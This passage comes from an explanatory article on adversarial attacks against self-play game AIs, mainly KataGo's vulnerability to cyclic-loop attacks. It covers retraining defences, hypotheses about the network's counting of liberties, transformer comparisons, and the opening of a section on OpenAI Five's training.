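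However, opponents that moved at random or not at all produced activations almost as unlikely, and each won less than 1% of games in the running contest and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30–50% in a penalty shootout. Most victims could evidently handle unfamiliar input that wasn't chosen to confuse them. Unfamiliar input may be necessary for this kind of attack, but the victim must also respond badly to that particular input.

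Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the first one had, but it exploited a different weakness by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. The runner's original mistake looks like a coverage error, because more training on that situation largely removed it.

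Retraining also made the runner worse against a normal blocker. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker, and one trained against both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that are useful against normal opponents but easy for an adversary to manipulate.

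### Two extra moves in ordinary positions

The attacks described so far all lead the victim into strange situations. Lan and colleagues instead started from positions in real games and added one or two stones that made no real difference, inside territory that one player already controlled. They required that these stones change the win probability estimated by KataGo with 800 visits by no more than 10 percentage points. They then looked for altered positions where a weaker setting of the same program made a serious mistake.

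An attack counted as successful if it found at least one such position in a game. The table shows the results for 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, played against itself. A serious mistake is an error of at least 50 percentage points in the chance of winning.

| KataGo's visits | Games with a wrong estimate of who is winning | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 100% |
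| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 visits, but its detailed results give 68%. Lan and colleagues showed a sample of the mistakes to three amateur players, who recognized all of the losing moves made without search and 70% of those made with it.

Of these attacks, this one comes closest to showing approximation error in familiar positions. Apart from the extra stones, the boards came from strong play of the kind that KataGo trains on. But the mistakes were rare. Across 99 games, the attack evaluated an average of about 128,000 altered positions per game, looking for one where KataGo's network alone would choose a losing move, and it found one in 92% of the games. By contrast, a loop fools KataGo almost every time. Search should remove such scattered mistakes most easily, and the success rates did fall at 50 visits.

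Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are not realistic. KataGo's network takes in the recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves, so the network receives a history in which KataGo has just chosen to waste a turn. This would rarely happen in self-play. They add that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign. This second objection is more relevant to whether anyone could use the attack in a game than to why the network makes the mistake. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot steer a program into these positions.

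The unusual history seems to be part of the reason. Lan and colleagues found that KataGo relied too heavily on the last move, and that in one example its network chose correctly when a different move came last. They then averaged the network's move probabilities across the original move order and a different order that led to the same board. Without search, this reduced the attack's success rate at inducing losing moves from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

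The remaining mistakes might come from the board itself, which would be evidence for approximation error, but half of each average still came from the misleading history. A cleaner test would place the extra stones much earlier in the move record, so the network receives the same board with a normal recent history.

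## Adding the missing positions to Go training

If KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because its training left out a kind of position, training the same network on such positions should stop the losses. David Wu, KataGo's creator, began adding them in December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues later tried a more intensive version. Both defences largely stopped the attacks used in training, but newly trained attackers still beat them.

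### KataGo's seeded starts

Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The first positions were written by hand and modelled on the original adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other loops that KataGo misjudged, and as their positions were added to training, the share of games started this way rose to a few tenths of a percent. Because the loop already exists in these games, search is more likely to find the capture, and the result can then correct the value network.

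Up to mid-2022, KataGo's training produced about 51 rows of data per game. If that ratio held, KataGo played about 25 million games between December 2022 and May 2024, so even 0.08% is about 20,000 games, and 0.3% is about 74,000. In the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about the attack, Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Two months into the new training, he reported that KataGo's evaluations of many cyclic positions had changed dramatically and were still improving, although some cases seemed harder to learn. He thought this supported his view that loops had been too rare for the network to learn a rule that handles them.

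The first results favoured the coverage explanation. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits, and only about 6% when KataGo didn't search at all. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as long as its original training. After that, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. Each gain in win rate took more computing power than it had against the unprotected network, so they think that training KataGo much more on such positions might make attacks require too much computing power to be practical.

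### Later networks and new loops

Tseng and colleagues tested that possibility on two later versions of KataGo. The December 2023 network had 3.3 times as much of this training as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much, measured by the data KataGo had generated since the seeding began. The table shows the result of training a new attacker against each version.

| KataGo version | What the new attack looked like | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | With more search |
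|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before seeding | Loop usually in a corner | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | Loop in the middle of one side | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Almost the same shape inside the loop every time | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Large, oblong loop | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Seeding seems to have helped, since none of the later attackers did as well as the original. But the attackers' win rates rose from 2023 to 2024 even though KataGo kept training on loops, so another year of seeded games wasn't enough to make new attacks fail. We can't conclude from the rise that KataGo got worse, because the later two networks have a different design from the May 2023 one and the attackers didn't all receive the same training.

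In February 2024, between the last two versions, Wu added positions from the December 2023 attacker's games to the training. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, a faster drop than the original adversary's when seeding began. But the next attacker needed only 293 processor-days of extra training to find the large loop, compared with 1,098 for the one before it, although both started from the same earlier adversary.

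KataGo was probably always vulnerable to large loops. The attacker that used them also beat older networks, and at 65,536 visits it won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, while the attacker trained to beat that version won 27%. An attacker stops exploring once it finds a loop that works, so the loop it settles on is only one of those that would work.

A human could also still use the attack. The Go expert who had carried out the original attack by hand studied the new games and tried to copy them against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits using the loop from that network's own attacker, but he won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits using the large loop.

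In May 2024, KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these, so their results don't show how robust the larger networks are.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to loops. They took a copy of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on loops, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting attacker won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, though they estimate that the network already plays better than any human at 64. The attacker's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits.

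This attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, and it then needs to recapture one. The rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives.

KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, but in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about Tseng and colleagues' work, Wu reported that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. He also pointed out that similar shapes are fairly common in normal games, where the moves usually come in a different order, superko has no effect, and the shape is harmless. His best guess is that the network wrongly generalized from the many harmless cases to the rare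 exceptions.

The network is therefore familiar with the shape but not with the case where superko makes it dangerous. Retraining fixed this case quickly. After Wu added positions from the gift attack to the training data in February 2024, the same attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. By the definition used so far, the mistake this attacker had exploited was a coverage error. We don't know whether a different version of the gift attack would still work, because the attacker that was trained against the May 2024 network started from a cyclic adversary and kept using loops.

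Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions, although this attacker doesn't beat them. So the weakness is unlikely to be a side effect of training on loops.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's seeded games were a small share of its training and relied on people to supply the positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried iterated adversarial training, which gave adversarial games a larger share and did not need people to supply positions. They began with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary levelled off. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. They repeated this nine times.

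This gave the victim far more training. At KataGo's usual ratio of new data to training steps, the nine rounds would have included roughly six million rows from games against adversaries, though not all of those would contain a loop.

Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, but rarely reached 100%. Later victims with at least 16 visits also beat all the earlier adversaries. This is evidence against the explanation that the victim learns each defence and then forgets it. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* had proposed a version of this, in which the network can't recognize loops in general, so it learns to avoid them in one corner, unlearns that when the attacker moves to another corner, and keeps repeating this cycle. The victims didn't forget in this way, probably because games from every earlier round stayed in their training data.

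The adversaries still found new loops. They changed the loop's size and position, but mostly they changed the group of stones inside it, which was very large in the second round and small in the middle rounds. The last adversary, which no victim had trained against, built a small diamond inside the loop. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against that network. Training on hand-picked positions and training against nine rounds of adversaries had therefore left a similar gap.

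The victims' training partly carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network won only 5% of its games against the final victim, which had not trained against it. Each victim from the first four rounds had resisted that attacker better than the one before, so the improvement came from training against other loops. Training on a few kinds of loop protected the network against some others, but not against an attacker that could search for the remaining kinds.

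The final victim might have improved further with more training. During the last round, its win rate against the adversary it was training on stayed at about 97% with 300 visits, but rose from 49% to 74% with eight visits. The experiment also had little variety in its adversaries. The final victim had faced only nine, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the victims.

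The final victim was also weaker than the June 2022 network it started from, losing 66% of their games at 4,096 visits. Learning about loops may have used up capacity the network needed for ordinary Go. But Tseng and colleagues also simplified the training, for example by leaving out handicap games and rule variations, and this could explain the losses instead.

### Attackers that fail against deeper search

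The last adversary in this series built on eight earlier ones. To test the final victim against attackers without that history, Tseng and colleagues trained two more that had never played the intermediate victims. The first started from the early copy of the original adversary that didn't yet rely on loops, and it still learned to use them.

The atari adversary is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while the victim builds a long loop held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one point wide. The connection is normally safe because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other. Once the atari adversary has surrounded the loop, it threatens to split a joint. The victim closes the gap, and the adversary captures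 the whole loop on its next move. The victim could have saved the loop by capturing some of the stones in atari.

The atari adversary received less than 5% as much training as the victim and won 81% of its games when the victim used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its progress had levelled off. Similarly, the second attacker won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary trained against the unprotected network and quickly became effective against deeper search, so nine rounds of defence made strong attacks harder to find.

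The second attacker also passes for its first few moves. In one game, it placed no stone until move 9. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page of game records, suggests that the unusual number of stones on the board may put the victim in unfamiliar positions, but also that the passes may simply suit the way this attacker plays the rest of the board.

These failures at 4,096 visits don't prove that the victim is safe there. The last adversary from the nine rounds won more than half its games at that setting. Training progress is also hard to predict, since the original adversary improved little for several hundred processor-days and then improved abruptly. A stalled adversary may be stuck on one kind of loop while better kinds exist.

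### Where targeted positions worked better

People have also added positions other than loops to KataGo's training by hand. About 14% of its self-play games start from custom positions that rarely come up otherwise. Some of these come from the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated sequence of opening moves in one corner. Early versions of KataGo played it badly, and training on positions from it fixed the problem.

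Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer in much the same way as KataGo but without the custom positions, which provided an unplanned check on this repair. Ryan Li, a professional, played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early advantage and won. He agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game and lost. This isn't a perfect control because the transformer is a different type of network. But the weakness appeared in two programs that trained without the positions and disappeared from one of them after it trained on the positions, as we would expect from a coverage error.

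A more extreme case is problem 120 from *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. The original solution may be lost, and players have long argued about the answer. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones in atari, but capturing it at the wrong time loses a larger fight. In an All Things Go podcast interview, published by Go Magic as *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says a bot trained only on normal games is basically hopeless here, because in such games a group in that state can almost always be captured.

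Wu trained a version of KataGo on games that began from this one position. After about half a week, it mostly followed the existing human analysis and had found some promising new moves. Volunteers continued the training for months and checked its moves by hand. According to the interviewer, by February 2022, after about eleven months of training in total, they had a main line of 205 moves that ends with White one point ahead.

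Training on Problem 120 shows that the network can learn to handle a very strange position with enough practice. This is weaker evidence about loops, because the network was trained and tested from the same starting position. Nobody tested the specialized network on a related problem it hadn't seen. The problem also has no proven solution to compare the network's moves with.

Wu's work on 9-by-9 Go covers more than a single problem but less than the full-size game. He wanted to compile a guide to the best openings on the small board, but KataGo kept refuting its own moves. He trained one of its networks for a few more months on 9-by-9 games only, with a wider range of positions that included many it had misjudged. The network became much better, but its evaluations of many side variations are still doubtful, such as a 70% chance of winning where perfect play would give a definite result.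 Some of the improvement also came from specialization rather than the added positions, because the network no longer had to play well on other board sizes and could use all its capacity for this one.

Across these cases, targeted training worked better the narrower the target was. The Flying Dagger is complicated, but it starts from a known sequence of moves in a corner, whereas a loop can be almost any size and shape and sit almost anywhere on a large board.

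### One more unvisited kind, or poor generalization?

In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives a more recent account of how KataGo handles cyclic positions. The interview is undated. It was online by August 2026, but the interviewer describes the research on the attack as a year or two old, so Wu's account may not cover the newest networks. Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He says it still fails on some rare combinations of features, and he considers the underlying problem unsolved. He gives no win rates, and KataGo could evaluate most cyclic positions correctly and still lose often to an attacker that searches for the exceptions.

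On one reading, each new attack uses another unvisited kind of position. In his comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists features that can change the outcome of a fight around a loop, including the loop's size, how solidly its stones connect, whether the group inside can survive, how many liberties each group has, and whether the loop contains another loop. Ten such features with only two settings each would give 1,024 combinations, and real positions have more features and more settings. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well because they come up constantly, but it reaches very few cyclic ones. The repairs fit this reading, since each attack lost most of its effectiveness once training included its positions.

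Alternatively, the network may have seen plenty of loops without learning what they have in common. Tseng and colleagues lean toward this explanation because a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. In the variants they illustrate, the defender can simply capture the group inside the loop before the attacker captures the loop. The victim did not learn to do this reliably, even after training on six million rows of data from games against adversaries.

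Wu's explanation combines the two. He attributes the problem partly to the training data and partly to loops, which break rules of thumb that work for other groups. His example is the eye, an empty point enclosed by a group. A group with two real eyes cannot be captured. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because the opponent can then cut off and capture some of the stones around it. In a loop, those stones may still be connected around the loop, so two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. People also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it. Wu thinks a network needs examples of many more combinations.

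Which explanation fits better again depends on how broadly we define a kind of position. If all closed loops count as one kind, the evidence is mixed. Training on some loops improved the network's play against others, as the coverage explanation predicts, but the network still made the mistake after the most training anyone had tried. Some approximation error is therefore likely, though the training covered too few varieties of loop for us to be confident.

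Whether adding positions by hand can work depends on how fast the number of examples needed grows with the number of features. If the network can learn the effect of each feature separately and combine them, a moderately varied set of loops should be enough. If it needs examples of every combination, each additional feature with two possible values doubles the number of combinations, and positions added by hand will never cover them all. An experimenter could measure this by automatically generating loops with random combinations of features, holding some combinations out of training, and checking how quickly errors on those fall as the training set grows.

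## Inspecting and replacing the Go network

The number of loops KataGo needs to train on depends partly on how its network evaluates them. The most specific hypothesis about its mistake, from David Wu, is that the network counts some of a group's liberties more than once when the stones form a loop. Researchers have since compared the network's internal activity with and without a loop, and trained networks of other designs to see whether they make the same mistake.

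### Counting liberties around a loop

KataGo's network consists mostly of convolutional layers. Each layer updates the numbers stored for every point on the board, using only the numbers at that point and its neighboring points. Information therefore has to pass through many layers to cross the board.

Wu suggests that the network learns a simple way to count a group's liberties under this limit, by passing running totals along the stones. Suppose the total arriving at a stone from the east is 3, and the stone touches one more liberty. The network passes 4 to the next stone to the west. It does the same in the other direction, and the totals arriving at a stone from all sides add up to the liberties of the whole group. This works however much a group branches, as long as no two branches join.

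The method fails on a small loop, such as 16 stones around the edge of a five-by-five square, with enemy stones inside and only three liberties left, each touching a different stone. If the stones formed an open line with the same three liberties, the count at every stone would reach 3 and stay there. In the loop, the totals keep going around because there is no end where they can stop. The table shows the count at a stone that has no liberties of its own and sits opposite another such stone.

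| Steps | Count in an open line | Count in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 or fewer | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 3 | 9 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |

After eight steps, the totals from each direction have gone halfway round and the count is correct. Further steps count the same liberties again. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, so even at one step per block the count could reach 15. A large group with three liberties may be in serious danger, while one with 15 usually has plenty of time.

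A programmer would fix this by keeping a list of the points already counted. A network would have to pass along a record of where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity. Very small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause the problem, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear constantly in training.

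### Rare loops and a simpler rule

Wu's explanation depends on loops being both rare and hard to count. If vulnerable loops were common, the simple rule would often be wrong and training would probably replace it. Even a small number of loops might be enough to teach the network the right rule if it had no bias towards the simple one.

Wu's estimate that vulnerable loops arise in fewer than 0.1% of games is an impression from professional play, where a notable case appears only every few years and usually makes news among Go players. The rate in KataGo's own games might be higher or lower. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 57,000 such games among the 56.6 million that the attacked network learned from.

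Wu thinks the true rate was much lower, since the seeded games probably wouldn't have changed KataGo's evaluations so much if loops had already been almost as common without them. But the quality of the added positions may have mattered as much as their number. Wang and colleagues quote him as saying he spent hours adding contrasting cases by hand, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, or different numbers of eyes that looked false but were real. Ordinary games rarely contain such clear comparisons.

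Wu was more than 70% confident that this general picture is right, even if the details are wrong, but said he had no explicit evidence or confirmation for it. The detail about counting liberties does need changing, because a hand-written routine already gives KataGo's network the liberty counts for the current board. The routine is there because Go programs used to overlook the capture of very large groups. If the network double-counts, it must do so with something it works out for itself, such as a group's eyes or the liberties the group will have after several more moves. Wu's later comments about eyes that only look false fit this explanation better than a literal miscount of liberties.

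### Breaking the loop

The best support for the hypothesis comes from editing positions. Wu found that in many positions that KataGo misjudged, the mistake went away when he broke the loop but kept the enemy group inside it surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the loop's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. When a forum commenter objected that KataGo can solve other problems involving liberties inside a group, Wu replied that this was his point, since the program fails specifically when the surrounding stones link back to themselves.

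Wang and colleagues' own comparison of boards with and without a closed loop used three pairs of positions. They built one pair by hand, took another from a game between a team member and KataGo, and adapted the third from one of the adversary's games. The two boards in each pair differed in score by at most one point, but many KataGo versions evaluated them very differently in the first two pairs.

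Both boards in a pair are almost equally unusual, so the strangeness of the adversary's games can't explain the difference. But the test can't show why the network handles loops badly.

Wang and colleagues think the network probably still treats a group as a loop when it is one stone short of closing. Cutting the loop permanently with an enemy stone is therefore a stronger test than leaving a gap that the owner could fill.

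Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also badly misjudged the loops when Wu tried test positions on them by hand. A commenter on the forum post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* argues that this shared error is consistent with the original adversary rarely beating programs it hadn't trained against. The programs misjudge the same final positions, but they choose differently among moves that are almost equally good, which disrupts the memorized sequences the adversary uses to set up a loop. If this is right, the low win rates are weak evidence about whether the other programs evaluate loops correctly.

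### Activity inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the point in KataGo's calculation where the loop starts to matter. They compared how nine versions of the network evaluated the same boards without search: the one they had attacked, four earlier ones and four later ones. The two latest versions had trained on the loop positions added to KataGo's training.

The newest version's activations were close to those of the attacked version up to about layer 11. They then began to separate, and the difference was clear from around layer 21. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels differed across the entire board, and earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. When Wang and colleagues went back to the attacked version and broke the loop, the same channels changed in a similar way.

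They also tried a control pair in which the loop was already broken and the altered stone did not affect it. The channels no longer stood out. In a third pair, where the looped group was safe, the channels stood out again, but less strongly.

These results show that closing a loop has a specific effect inside the network, and that training on loops changes the part of the network where this effect occurs. The retrained network had the same design and size, so a network of this kind can respond differently to at least these loops. That favours coverage error as the explanation for the positions tested, though later attackers found other loops that still worked.

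The study doesn't show that the network double-counts anything. Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 comes after the layers where the differences begin, so these channels may reflect the mistake rather than cause it. They might carry the network's estimate of who is winning. Closing the loop changes that estimate drastically, so any channel that carried it would change across the whole board. The channels also change sign depending on whose turn it is, as a measure of who is winning might. The control pair can't rule this out, because its altered stone doesn't change who is winning either. A better control would change the estimate as much as closing a loop does, without closing one.

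A more direct test would alter the two main channels and check whether the evaluation changes with them, because a network doesn't necessarily rely on everything that can be read from its activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) illustrates this with models that learn to continue records of chess games. It uses probes, small added networks that read the board position from a model's activations. Training a model together with its probe should have improved its internal representation of the board, but it hardly made the model follow the rules more reliably.

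*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) intervened on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. It first read off the move each layer would choose if the calculation stopped there. In some puzzles, middle layers found the right move but the final output was a different one. Steering the network's activations away from a learned preference for safe play recovered the right move in most of these puzzles. The training target would have put almost all its weight on that move, so the target didn't cause these errors.

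The same method could show whether some middle layer of KataGo detects that a loop is in danger before later layers override that result. If so, the network can already make the right calculation, and the error comes from how it combines that calculation with its usual assumptions. That would count against Wu's account, in which the calculation itself goes wrong. It wouldn't settle the question of coverage, because training on more positions where the usual assumptions fail might lead a network to give more weight to the right calculation.

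### A transformer trained by self-play

If Wu's hypothesis is right, a vision transformer might judge loops better, because it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

Tseng and colleagues then trained one with 16 layers, using only self-play games. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the strongest human professionals. *Vision transformer*, the project's page about the experiment, describes three games against professionals, two of which the program won.

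The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits, although a novice-level opponent would normally have no chance against a program this strong. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. A human expert on the team also beat the transformer at that setting with a cyclic attack.

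One recorded game shows that the transformer's mistake goes beyond failing to attack the stones inside the loop. The adversary built its inner group in the centre by move 49, and the transformer completed a loop around it at move 248. Seven moves later, the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally have removed the danger. But it then let the adversary build another group in the empty space, and it had lost the loop by move 283.

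The transformer misjudged loops even on 11-by-11 boards, and it can connect distant points in one step, so the problem probably isn't just that information can't travel far enough. Wu's hypothesis doesn't require information to fall short, since double-counting happens when information travels too far round the loop.

### Does the transformer result implicate self-play?

In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues treat convolution as ruled out as the cause and name self-play as a likely remaining one. Later they are more cautious, saying the shared weakness lies in AlphaZero-style training "or deep learning more generally". They also leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

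The cautious version is better supported. The experiment shows that a network can have this weakness without convolutions, but convolutions could still contribute to it in KataGo. The transformer may also have the bias that Wu describes. Counting liberties without keeping track of duplicates is a simpler rule for any learner, which is why programmers who write similar routines can easily make the same mistake. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but whether they belong to one group depends on every link between them. The transformer may still have to work this out over several layers, and it isn't guaranteed to learn to do so correctly for loops.

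The transformer also had far less training than the KataGo network that the original adversary attacked: 563 GPU-days, compared with an estimated 21,681. The adversary's further training took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total. A transformer with as much training as KataGo might have been harder to beat, or it might have been just as vulnerable, since that amount of training didn't protect KataGo.

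There is some evidence on whether a deeper network would help, but only for convolutional designs. Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo networks with 18, 40 and 60 blocks after training on loops began. For the same amount of training data, all three became more resistant to the original adversary at about the same rate, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than depth. But depth wasn't the only difference, because the 18-block networks use a newer kind of block. Resisting one fixed adversary is also easier than resisting a newly trained one.

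### Networks trained on human games

If self-play causes the mistake, a network that learns from human games should avoid it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a test of this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, although they designed their experiment to compare networks. They trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, and the other was a hybrid with three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones.

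They then took positions with loops from 24 of the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo. The networks predicted who would own the stones at the end of the game, and each played the adversary 30 times from every position. The table also includes a test on ladders.

| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error when judging loops | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
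| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The convolutional network's results are the most relevant to Tseng and colleagues' argument. It had never played against itself, and its training games came from many people with different styles, yet it lost most of the games, so self-play is not necessary for the mistake. Vulnerable loops are probably rare in both the human games and KataGo's own games. Wu estimates that a million human games would contain fewer than 1,000 of them.

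The difference between the two networks points to approximation error. They learned from the same games for the same number of training steps, yet the hybrid lost about a third as often. General playing strength probably doesn't explain this, because the gap was much smaller against a set of older KataGo networks, where the hybrid won 60.9% of games and the convolutional network won 53.6%.

The hybrid still didn't judge loops reliably. Ownership runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a confident mistake has a squared error of 4 and a correct prediction has an error of 0. An average of 1.07 is equivalent to being confidently wrong about roughly a quarter of the stones and right about the rest. It is also slightly worse than the 1 a network would score by always predicting 0, which represents complete uncertainty.

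Ju and colleagues also didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid, so the 23.91% is a minimum. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary until that adversary trained against it. The two experiments use different starting positions, so we can't compare their loss rates directly.

The hybrid may still be a fairer test of what transformers add. Ju and colleagues did use self-play in 9-by-9 Go, where they tested several six-block designs against a set of KataGo networks. A network with only transformer blocks won 39.85% of games, one with only convolutional blocks won 54.60%, and the best hybrid won 60.80%. They think convolutions matter for recognizing local patterns. Judging a loop requires local as well as distant information, because a single cut between neighbouring stones can break it. A pure transformer could fail at the local part even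 if attention helps with the distant part.

### Ladders as a common pattern

The ladder results are clearer evidence of approximation error because ladders are common. Ju and colleagues collected about 1.66 million ladder patterns from their human games, more than one per game if they used the full collection. Lack of exposure is therefore a poor explanation for the convolutional network's mistakes. Changing the network's design greatly reduced these mistakes, even though the training games stayed the same.

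To measure this, Ju and colleagues froze each trained network and trained a small probe to predict from the network's activations whether the threatened stones would escape. Half of the ladders ended in escape and half in capture. A prediction also counted as wrong if the probe was too uncertain, so the convolutional network's 59.15% accuracy doesn't mean that the probe predicted the opposite outcome for the other 40.85%.

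Like the chess probes, this test measures what a probe can read from a network, not what the network uses to choose a move. The hybrid might have the information about a ladder and still play it badly. The result also comes from small networks, and KataGo avoids much of the problem because its hand-written routine supplies the answer. The result is still good evidence that a network can fail on a pattern it has seen many times, and that a different network can learn more from the same games.

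### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo itself has now moved to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, with networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. In late August, the project uploaded the first transformers to its main training run and began switching self-play to them. On 15 September it reported that training was fast and healthy, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems. The site doesn't report how well they judge loops.

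These networks would allow a better test than Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which had far less training than KataGo and none of its added positions. But comparing them with the 2022 network would not separate the effect of the new design from that of several years of extra data. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix blind spots and particular misjudgements was continuing through 2025, so the newer networks have probably been trained on many more loops.

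A fair comparison would train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same KataGo games until they played about equally well, then train new adversaries against each with the same amount of compute. If the transformer were much harder to beat with a loop, the convolutional design would account for much of the weakness. If both were equally easy to beat, the cause would more likely be something the networks share, such as the games they learned from or a bias towards the simpler rule. Repeating the comparison with more loops in the training games would help separate those two causes.

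## Losses to human players in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Outside board games and poker, the best-known self-play agents are OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind released its agent, so outside researchers couldn't train adversaries against it or retrain it on chosen states. Most of the evidence about the agents' weaknesses comes from games they lost to people. Neither agent searched ahead during a game, so we can't compare the network alone with the network plus search.

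### How OpenAI Five trained

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, who earns gold and spends it on items. Three paths called lanes, guarded by towers, connect the bases. Computer-controlled units called creeps march along the lanes and attack enemies they meet. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

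*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes the final agent, in which five copies of one network each control a hero and choose about 20,000 actions in a typical game. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. OpenAI included the past versions to prevent what it calls strategy collapse, in which the agent forgets how to play against other styles.

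Training added a copy of the current agent to the pool of past versions every ten iterations. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the chance pᵢ that training picked it was proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. Whenever the current agent beat version i, that version's score fell by

0.01 / (N · pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions. If version i won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ cancels out how often a version plays, so on average each score falls in proportion to how often that version loses. Suppose the pool stays at 100 versions, and two of them start with equal scores. One always loses to the current agent and the other loses half the time. After 20,000 games against the pool, training picks the better version about 2.7 times as often as the other, and after 100,000 games about 150 times as often.

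This rule keeps the agent practising against old versions that can still beat it. But a strategy that no version tried can't enter the pool, and a strategy that always loses gradually drops out of it, as move B did in the two-decision game.

OpenAI saw that kind of fading in practice. When it let the network control an action that a script had previously handled, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use it. Berner and colleagues report that the agent then missed the few situations where the action helps, and could forget or never learn the parts of the game that depend on it. Early agents also learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful monster that rewards the team that kills it, because they were too weak to win the fight. They would have kept avoiding it even once they were strong enough.

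OpenAI randomized the training games to widen the range of states its agents visited. It set Roshan's health anywhere between zero and the full value, so that weak agents sometimes beat him. It varied the heroes' starting gold, speed and other attributes, and drew each team's heroes at random from a pool of 17. It also altered the items heroes bought and assigned heroes to random lanes, with a penalty for leaving them.

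The best evidence that randomization helped comes from the earlier one-on-one bot. OpenAI (2018) reports that its first agent, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but got confused against humans. After OpenAI randomized the units' properties, the agent began to beat humans. Later, one tester kept beating it, but he started to lose after OpenAI increased the randomization. That fits a coverage error, but OpenAI doesn't report how many games he played, what he was doing, or how much ordinary training the bot received in the meantime. Berner and colleagues tested only one randomization by switching it off, the lane assignments, and it made little difference early in training.

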